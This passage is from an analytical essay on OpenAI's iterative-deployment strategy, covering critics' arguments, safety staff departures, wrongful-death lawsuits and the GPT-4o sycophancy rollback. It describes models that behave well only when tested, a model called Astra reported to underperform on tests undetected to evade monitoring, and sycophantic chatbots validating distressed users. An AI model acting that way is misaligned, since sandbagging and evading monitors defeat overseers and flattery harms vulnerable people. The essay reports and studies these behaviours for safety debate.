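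This argument holds even if disaster is uncertain. Trial and error works because people learn from each mistake and use that knowledge the next time, which they can't do after extinction. A run of successes doesn't prove that the risk is small. If each new model had a 1-in-100 chance of causing an unrecoverable failure, fifty releases in a row would still go well about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and a company that had got through them would probably believe it had learned to release models safely.

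The essay also argues that developers can get evidence without building more powerful systems. The theory that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones already has support from the last 50,000 years, when many species of large animals died out around the time humans reached their regions. People could test the theory again by building AI systems smarter than themselves and competing with them, but they have no scientific obligation to run an experiment they expect to kill them. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because those animals did not design or train humans. It is evidence of what superior intelligence can do to others, but much weaker evidence of what a designed system would try to do.

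A MIRI author compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer, and with a 1997 Mobil advertisement about global warming. The comparison seems too harsh. Those advertisements played down a danger, whereas OpenAI admits that its technology could be dangerous, and the word "just" in its statement leaves some room for theory. But OpenAI does resemble those companies in one respect, since it profits from going ahead and has decided that uncertainty favours doing so.

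OpenAI can reply that nothing it sells is a superintelligence, so people can survive errors with its present products. It wrote the Preparedness Framework so that proof would replace trial and error before it built anything whose errors people might not survive. The essay responds by examining OpenAI's plan for aligning a superintelligence, a problem nobody has solved. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help to solve it, though it says this is "not yet proven". The company therefore needs a model capable enough to do the research but not to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where those two levels of capability are, or whether there is any gap between them. Unless AI becomes useful for the research well before it becomes dangerous, OpenAI will have no safe place to stop, however much it has learned from its weaker products.

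### Lessons that may not carry over

OpenAI's case also depends on developers learning something from each system about the next, and in 2025 the company supported this by calling progress "continuous". MIRI's author points out that forecasters use that word for progress that follows the trend in past data, which can still be extremely fast. OpenAI itself expected a future world that differs from today's more than today's differs from the world of the 1500s. The author reads this as a forecast of centuries of change within a few years, although OpenAI wrote only that the effects would start within that time. On either reading, people might be able to predict the change and still be unable to manage it.

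Mowshowitz worries about "phase changes", points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat, though he doesn't expect an instant jump to AGI. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research could each count as one, because each opened up new ways to use AI. He expects the most important ones to come later. The new abilities that make failure most dangerous may then also cause safety methods to fail.

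Deception is the clearest example. Testers infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests, which works only if it behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them will pass, and each further test will make the developer more confident without making the model safer. Ordinary use may not reveal the problem either, if the model behaves badly only when it has an opportunity that weaker models never had. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being caught, which makes this concern less speculative than it was in 2025.

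OpenAI's usual answer is to stack several protections, so that one catches what another misses. Mowshowitz approves, but he fears that in a crisis "all relevant correlations go to 1". If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four, but if the skill that defeats one also defeats the others, one in ten does. He suggests that when the stakes are high, a developer should count the extra layers together as at most one more chance. In 1990, Short made the same objection to Wildavsky's faith in backups. It seems even more apt here, because whatever is trying to get past the safeguards may be able to reason about all of them.

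OpenAI conceded part of this in 2023, when it wrote that its alignment techniques depended on people's ability to supervise AI and would therefore not scale to superintelligence. In the basic version of these techniques, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. If the raters can't tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one, the training rewards whatever convinces them. MIRI's author complains that OpenAI left the 2023 admission out of its 2025 statement. As an example of a method that scales, OpenAI cited its finding that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in AI-written summaries, but it had published that finding a year before the admission. The author also quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman doubted that isolated computers and compulsory human approval would stop anything "except accidental errors".

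A good reply is that dangerous behaviour will probably appear first in weak and clumsy forms. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is when problems such as a model deceiving its operator "begin to surface". A developer that catches a model lying clumsily can study how the lying arose and try to train it away before a model can lie well. The phase changes on Mowshowitz's list also support the reply, since developers got through all of them. But none of the models involved could have stopped OpenAI from withdrawing it, so they are poor evidence about a model that could.

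Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often and change little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another. His condition is hard to meet because frequent releases leave less time to learn from each model, even though small changes make the lessons more applicable to the next one.

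Mowshowitz would keep iterative deployment but require developers to also use it to work out when to stop. He would allow a developer to be much more aggressive with a model it hosts than with one whose weights it publishes. He doesn't say what evidence should make a developer stop.

### Who has to prove what

Brundage disputed OpenAI's description of its caution over GPT-2 as outsized. He also wrote on X that the passage seemed to set up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems", as Nolan reported.

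The words "overwhelming" and "imminent" cause different problems. Overwhelming evidence of a new kind of harm usually exists only after someone has suffered it. Requiring imminence makes developers start building safeguards late. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a good safeguard takes a year to build. Staff would have to start when models had only an eighth of the ability that worries them, and a colleague could easily call them alarmist then. Mowshowitz argues more generally that people who judge exponential growth by the effects they can already see, and refuse to respond "too early", will respond too late.

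Brundage asks only that developers take incomplete evidence seriously, which is close to the mildest versions of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The MIRI essay demands much more. It argues that if a company says it may be creating something far more intelligent than humanity, which it can't control and which could cause extinction, the company must demonstrate that this won't happen. This is close to requiring proof of harmlessness, which Thierer says hardly any technology could provide. The demand has a stronger basis than those of most precautionary campaigners, because the companies themselves have described extinction as possible.

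OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on Brundage's criticism, but its practice partly addresses it. The burden of proof shifts once a model reaches a threshold, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without requiring proof of imminent danger.

Brundage's warning still applies outside the tracked categories. OpenAI studies models that hide their abilities or undermine their safeguards, but it has set no thresholds for this behavior, so someone who wants to delay a release because of it has no rule to cite. The warning also applies within the tracked categories before the group has made a finding, because the attitude Brundage described could determine which test results the group takes seriously.

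### How release changes the competition

Another objection is that releasing a model may lead rivals to release sooner, leaving every developer less time to study each model before building the next. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT's launch to a Rorschach test leaves out the launch's main effect. It was a "starting gun" that greatly increased use, interest and spending across the industry. It also brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company.

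The early events fit this account. ChatGPT had a hundred million users within two months, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a new $10 billion investment in OpenAI. New Savanna (2026), a personal blog, attributes a chain of decisions that reshaped AI research to the shock of that success. The launch may not have caused the events that followed, though, and Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

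Later evidence leaves little doubt that OpenAI faces competitive pressure. In December, Fortune (2025) described a "code red" at the company over Google's Gemini, which had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell in November, the second monthly decline of 2025. In 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn", and that the demands on safety continued to increase (quoted in AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*). The memo is good evidence that the time for learning has shrunk, but Chen attributed the shorter cycles to faster training, which could come from better tools as well as from competition.

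There is also good evidence that the race began before ChatGPT. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that OpenAI's founders feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI. OpenAI already expressed concern about a race in its 2018 Charter, and by August 2019 several other groups had replicated GPT-2.

ChatGPT probably sped up a race that was already under way. Nobody can say by how much, because nobody knows when another company would have launched a popular chatbot if OpenAI had waited. A defender of the launch could argue that if the race was coming anyway, it was better for it to start while the models were too weak to do great harm. That argument is reasonable for 2022, but it gets weaker with each generation of models, because speeding up the race now means speeding up work on much more dangerous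 systems.

Mowshowitz mentions two further effects that a developer cannot reverse by withdrawing a model. Rivals can copy some of the model's abilities by studying its answers, and each quick release makes quick release more normal for other developers. Both are much stronger objections to general release than to trials inside a company.

### What former staff report

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reported that he described disagreements that had reached a breaking point and called for cultural change. He and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who left at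 the same time, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team after they left.

Leike's complaint has some support from other people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, and half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the company never kept the promise. After Leike resigned, Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

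Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish, and that nearly half of the staff who once focused on long-term risks had left. OpenAI did not respond. If Kokotajlo was right, this weakens the case for iterative deployment, because society can't learn from findings that a company discourages its staff from publishing.

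More people left over the next two years. The Obsolete Newsletter reported that Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years and that OpenAI disbanded his AGI readiness team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* covered a change in who led the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed further departures that summer, including that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

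A list of departures is weaker evidence than it first appears, because people also leave for better jobs or over personal disagreements, and satisfied employees rarely speak to newspapers. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic and then to another AI start-up, so his departure was hardly a protest against building advanced AI. Staff accounts of particular decisions and resources deserve more weight than the number of departures.

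David Robinson's testimony bears most directly on the combination of iterative deployment and thresholds. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He explained his resignation, after three and a half years at OpenAI, in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the scale of those failures grows as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach as an example.

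Robinson blames the culture more than any gap in the rules he helped write, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If he is right, a stricter framework would help only a little, because the same hurried people would apply it.

Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, adds that he could not recall a single colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. The comparison supports his demand for expertise but not quite his slogan that "the time for trial and error is over". Airlines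 became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, and the nuclear industry changed a good deal after Three Mile Island. Both industries also require proof of safety and approval before anyone flies a new aircraft or starts a reactor.

OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reported that the company also pointed to tighter security in research, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. OpenAI had shelved a launch of Astra that same week after the model failed its safety tests, so its claim about pausing had some basis. But Robinson's charge is about the care taken between such pauses, and a company could pause several times a year and still rush the rest of its work.

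### Why these critics doubt that a company can police itself

These critics think OpenAI concedes their main point by setting thresholds. To set one, OpenAI has to predict a danger before anyone has suffered it, and all of Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation then apply. Once OpenAI accepts that some dangers must be predicted before they cause harm, it can no longer dismiss a warning merely because nobody has seen the harm. The critics and OpenAI still disagree about how early prediction has to start and who decides.

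Many of these critics don't want OpenAI to decide alone. Mowshowitz thinks that iterative deployment is "primarily a business case", and that the safety case just happened to support the same policy in 2025. If so, OpenAI's past good conduct is weak evidence of how it will act in the future, because for years the safe choice and the profitable one were mostly the same. The thresholds matter only when those choices differ, and a delay then costs the company money, perhaps for months, while rivals keep selling.

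Schneier and Sanders add a historical reason for doubt, arguing that the founders of OpenAI and later Anthropic each claimed their laboratory could be trusted to develop AI for everyone's benefit, but that market incentives then captured both. OpenAI's own rules also make an exception for competition when rivals release dangerous models. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson too concluded that pressure for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

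The position of safety staff inside OpenAI is harder to judge. In 2026 the company merged its safety teams into its research organisation, saying this would give them a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", The Next Web reported. AI Datum Point objects that the teams now report to a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. Staff closer to launch decisions may influence them earlier, but they may also find it harder to oppose their managers.

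OpenAI has some internal checks. In September Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment work, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the safety committee that oversees these decisions. He had warned of a serious risk that accelerating AI would lead, in the very near future, to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. His appointment suggests that OpenAI wants more than approval. But one member can't determine what a committee does under pressure, and outside control has its own problems. Schneier and Sanders propose that the government own the laboratories if the markets reject them, yet officials who wanted a military advantage might be as impatient as investors.

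### What waiting would teach, and which harms are recoverable

The best reply to all these critics is that waiting by itself yields little evidence. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 in the laboratory for two more years, its staff would probably have kept preparing for political disinformation and missed the dubious medical advertisements. Nobody discovered from theory alone that a particular long-running model would look for ways around its barriers. The advice to wait until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely also includes no test for when that condition has been met. A developer could wait ten years and be no better prepared, while less careful competitors caught up.

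This reply is strong against a pause in which nobody does anything, but MIRI's author explicitly rejects the choice between never building superintelligence and building it as fast as possible. Researchers could spend years studying existing models. Robinson wants companies to develop more safety expertise and research before they build more capable systems, which would also produce evidence. A pause can't provide experience of the next model, so its value depends on how much people can learn about that model from the present ones. OpenAI's own claim that lessons carry over from one system to the next implies that a pause to study today's models would be useful. Critics who say that lessons don't carry over have to explain why such a pause would help.

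Much of the remaining disagreement is about which harms people can recover from. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for the most severe harms and treats fraud and most persuasion as things it can correct. MIRI's author concentrates on extinction, which everyone agrees is irreversible, though they disagree about how likely it is. Advocates of permissionless innovation reply that regulation can also cause irreversible losses, as when a patient dies while regulators study a medicine. But that loss differs in kind from extinction, because other patients and doctors survive to learn from it and change the rule.

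Mowshowitz's hardest case falls between recoverable and unrecoverable harm. He fears that people will hand one decision after another to AI systems because each transfer makes some task cheaper or faster, until humans no longer control much that matters. No single step would require a misaligned model or a malicious user. A firm that lets an AI system approve its loans could return the job to people the next day. But once all its competitors used AI for loan approval, switching back might put the firm out of business. It is hard to say when in this process the harm becomes unrecoverable.

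## The objection that users become test subjects

Some critics argue that if a company releases a product partly to find out what goes wrong with it, its users are taking part in an experiment without being asked. This objection is to something OpenAI already does, whereas critics who fear catastrophe worry mostly about models that nobody has built yet.

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, made this objection in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. Altman had just told a developers' conference that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address AI's safety challenges. Mizrahi called the phrase "utterly empty as a safety measure", because releasing a faulty product repeatedly doesn't fix it. He argued that nobody would take a drug company seriously if it made the same announcement about a medicine with known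 safety problems. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it for general use, using evidence from volunteers who gave informed consent. Mizrahi wants AI companies to carry the same burden of proof.

"Utterly empty" goes too far, since OpenAI did use what it learned from GPT-3's customers to catch misuse it hadn't expected. Drug makers also learn from release, and Mizrahi himself mentions the trials that continue after a drug goes on sale. His objection is stronger as a complaint about order, because drug companies test on volunteers before they sell to the public, whereas OpenAI opened ChatGPT to almost everyone on its first day.

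### Van de Poel's conditions

In a 1983 textbook, Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experiment and proposed informed consent as the main test of whether an experiment is acceptable. Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, accepts the description but thinks consent is the wrong test. A developer often can't identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to others. Consent also has to be informed, and the necessary information about a new technology may not exist yet.

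Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, starts from much the same premise as OpenAI. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, it may be too entrenched to change. Drawing on Wildavsky, he favors introducing a technology gradually and learning from the results, because forecasting only partly solves this problem. But he attaches sixteen conditions, adapted from the ethics of medical research. He wrote seven years before ChatGPT, so the verdicts below on the 2022 launch and the service since then are not his.

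| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try other reasonable ways of learning first | Partly met | OpenAI tests its models, but ran no large volunteer trial of ChatGPT |
| 2. Monitor risks and protect privacy | Partly met | OpenAI watches for abuse; its handling of children's data is in dispute |
| 3. Be able and willing to adapt or stop | Met | OpenAI hosts the model and has reversed a faulty update |
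| 4. Contain risks as far as is reasonable | Partly met | Refusals and account bans stop some harmful uses |
| 5. Scale up deliberately | Not met | ChatGPT had a hundred million users within two months |
| 6. Stay flexible and avoid lock-in | Partly met | Users can switch, but other firms have built products on OpenAI's models |
| 7. Don't undermine resilience | Partly met | People learn about AI by using it, but may also come to depend on it |
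| 8. Have reason to expect social benefits | Met | Hundreds of millions of people choose to use it every week |
| 9. Divide responsibilities clearly | Not met | OpenAI and users' families disagree in court about who had to prevent harm |
| 10. Inform the subjects | Partly met | OpenAI called the launch a "research preview", without explaining the risks as a trial would |
| 11. Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | Not met | No such body approved the launch |
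| 12. Let subjects influence the experiment | Partly met | Users can rate answers but can't vote on a release |
| 13. Let subjects withdraw | Partly met | Users can leave, but people whom they might harm can't |
| 14. Protect vulnerable subjects | Not met at launch, partly met since | Major protections for teenagers came almost three years later |
| 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly | Partly met | Benefits are wide, but the worst harms fall on a few |
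| 16. Make harm reversible, or compensate for it | Not met | Nobody can reverse a death, and compensation depends on unfinished lawsuits |

Van de Poel says his framework is not a checklist and that a good enough moral reason can override any of its conditions, so the verdicts on each condition should not be added into a score. OpenAI does best on the conditions about changing the product and worst on those about who decides and who bears the losses.

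The failure to scale up deliberately probably matters most, because it was the easiest to avoid. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 3,000 volunteers would have only about a 3% chance of including one such person, which supports OpenAI's claim that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory. Among 800 million users, the chatbot would harm 8,000. But a stage with 300,000 users would have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and would harm about three people on average. OpenAI would still have to notice the harm and connect it with the chatbot, which takes time as well as enough users. GPT-3's private beta came closer to this kind of staged release than ChatGPT's launch did.

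Van de Poel replaces individual consent with collective approval, and adds the rights to influence the experiment and to leave it so that a majority can't sacrifice a few people. ChatGPT users accept terms of service, which is some evidence that they agreed to use a product, but much weaker evidence that they agreed to help discover its dangers.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, claiming wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

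OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer that November, the company said Adam's chat history showed that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) also said the parents had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

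TechSpot quotes OpenAI's further defense that Adam's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. PC Gamer reported a statement from the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying "to find fault in everyone else".

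Whatever its legal merits, the defense fits badly with iterative deployment, because OpenAI hopes to learn from uses it did not foresee. A company has also plainly foreseen any use that its terms ban.

In November 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their relatives, filed seven more suits. Four of the seven people had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). In February 2026, a judge agreed to handle twelve cases together and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Adam's father had opposed the move, which OpenAI supported.

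By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court seems to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for any of the deaths, and the families' accounts of the chatbot's role remain allegations.

### What OpenAI changed for teenagers

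On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. The next month it introduced parental controls. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features, and get an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applying stricter settings to those who seem to be under 18.

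The timing suggests that the lawsuit and its publicity sped up these changes, though OpenAI may have already planned some of them. The changes are a fair example of learning from release, but they depended little on discovering a new kind of danger, since anyone could have predicted in 2022 that unhappy teenagers would talk to a chatbot about how they felt.

A newer case raises doubts about how well the protections work. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, about seven months after the parental controls appeared. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he said the conversations had convinced his son that someone with his character was bound to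 suffer. Parental controls help only if a parent has a reason to turn them on. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, and his family "were not worried".

### Why the thresholds miss these harms

None of this would have triggered the Preparedness Framework, which covers only severe harm in its three tracked categories. These deaths happened one at a time, in different homes, so they could in principle add up to the thousands that count as severe harm without any single event looking like a catastrophe.

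Size is only part of the explanation, because the thresholds measure what a model can do, while the families complain about how a model behaved towards someone in distress. A model doesn't need much ability to cause that kind of harm. A weak model that agrees with everything a desperate person writes could be more dangerous to him than a strong one that detects his distress and urges him to call someone. So OpenAI could lower its High threshold considerably and still not catch the problem.

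OpenAI has other policies and tests for self-harm. But for a model below the High threshold, the framework puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks it is dangerous, and people outside the company usually get their evidence only after someone has been hurt.

### Choice, benefits and ordinary products

OpenAI's defenders can reply that nobody has to use ChatGPT. That is a good answer for an adult who asks it for recipes or gets poor tax advice from it, but a weaker one for a child or someone whose judgment is failing. It does not work at all for people who never used ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported a suit by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. The heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

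Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 have also sued OpenAI. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that the company failed to report the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". If that is true, OpenAI's monitoring worked, but nobody acted on it in time. Even fully informed consent from users would not have protected the victims.

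The appeal to wide benefits has more force. Van de Poel rejects an individual veto for this reason, and a chatbot that helps hundreds of millions of people could be worth having even if it harms some of them. It may also have talked some people out of suicide, but those cases wouldn't lead to lawsuits. Nobody has a reliable count of the people helped or harmed. But a large total benefit doesn't settle what OpenAI owes the people it harms. Medical researchers who run a valuable trial still have to protect vulnerable patients and treat those who are injured.

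Defenders also point out that ordinary products improve after sale. Carmakers learn from crashes, and nobody describes drivers as test subjects. The comparison is reasonable, but makers of ordinary products can be held strictly liable for defects, even if they weren't careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside those rules. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company told a federal court in a Florida case over a 2025 mass shooting that ChatGPT can't be considered a product. It is hard to defend early release by comparing ChatGPT with cars while denying that product liability law applies to it.

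### Whether the courts correct errors fast enough

The reply closest to permissionless innovation is that courts will correct the problem, as Thierer expects them to for most products. The ChatGPT cases directly test this claim.

They have been slow. Fifteen months after the Raines sued, the cases were still at an early stage. Lawyers told the court in July 2026 that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. In August the judge was still approving which lawyers would lead it, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). OpenAI releases new models every few months, so a verdict will probably concern a model that most users stopped using long before.

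Courts can move faster when someone asks them to prevent a specific harm. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that within about a week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked. But OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the woman knew whom she was afraid of. Most of the other families learned of the danger too late to ask for such an order.

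A defender of Thierer's scheme could say that the threat of a large payment matters more than the verdict, so the legal system's slowness is tolerable. The changes for teenagers support this, since OpenAI made them within months and without a court order. But OpenAI was also under pressure to make them from press coverage and worried politicians, so it is difficult to say how much the lawsuits achieved. The threat also came after OpenAI had run ChatGPT for almost three years, although negligence law had existed throughout.

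Litigation also addresses some harms better than others. Suicide usually has several causes, so it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, and OpenAI has already pointed to Adam's mental health and circumstances. People who have merely become lonelier or less able to think for themselves are unlikely to sue.

State governments can fill part of that gap. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight states' main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Such suits are close to the enforcement against deceptive practices that Thierer recommends, and they can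 address a pattern of conduct that no single family could prove, but these came almost four years after ChatGPT's launch.

Much now depends on whether judges treat ChatGPT as a product. If they do, the families can argue that its design was defective, for example because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If they accept that it is a service, the families would probably have to show that OpenAI was careless, which is harder when the company can point to more than a hundred referrals to help in one boy's chats. In that case OpenAI, which needed no one's approval to release ChatGPT, would also face less of the liability that Thierer offers as the substitute for approval.

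## What release has revealed that testing missed

OpenAI's argument that some faults appear only after release rests partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one conversation out of every 100,000, and staff test it on 10,000 conversations much like real ones. Each conversation goes well with a probability of 0.99999, so the probability that at least one goes badly is:

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095

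Suppose a chatbot fails in one of every 100,000 conversations, on average. A test of 10,000 conversations would find the failure only about 9.5% of the time. If the company then releases the chatbot and people have 10 million conversations with it, the expected number of failures is 100. That many is often enough to work out what sets the failure off.

But those 100 failures also harm people, most of whom never agreed to look for faults, and a later fix can't reverse all of the harm.

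The example also understates what testing can do. Staff could test more conversations or choose them better. If they suspect that the chatbot fails mainly when people talk about suicide, and it fails in one in 1,000 such conversations, a test of 10,000 of them would produce about ten failures and almost certainly catch at least one. Release has its biggest advantage over testing when a failure is rare and nobody has guessed where to look.

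Even after release, someone has to notice a harm. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had users' conversations, but in early 2025 its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching the conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when people emailed Altman and other leaders about incredible conversations with a chatbot that, they said, understood them as no person ever had. The reporters eventually found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

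Slow harms are even harder to detect. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot over several months may have hundreds of conversations with it that each look friendly and harmless to a reviewer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented fault that OpenAI discovered through public release was in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

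The fault came from the reward signals, which score a model's answers during training on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

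Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back every day.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new version in what it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this version felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never put its worry into a formal report. Either way, OpenAI's leaders knew that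 experts had doubts and launched because users liked the update, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the update was not working as intended, and late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and it withdrew the update about four days after it reached everyone, which would have been impossible if the model's weights had been published.

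Within days, OpenAI removed the flattery that people found ridiculous, but it left a milder kind in place for months. The version it restored dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included that one, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an earlier version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. A less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August.

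Complaints are a poor way to find milder sycophancy. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the bug was in the model's personality. Users notice an outage, but those who enjoy being told they are brilliant have no reason to report a fault, and some of them may be the people it harms most.

### How much OpenAI could have foreseen

The A/B test missed this failure because it measured whether users approved of the answers, and the fault was that the answers were too geared toward winning approval. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Sample size mattered little, since the update flattered people in ordinary conversations, and a few hundred conversations would have been enough to show the problem.

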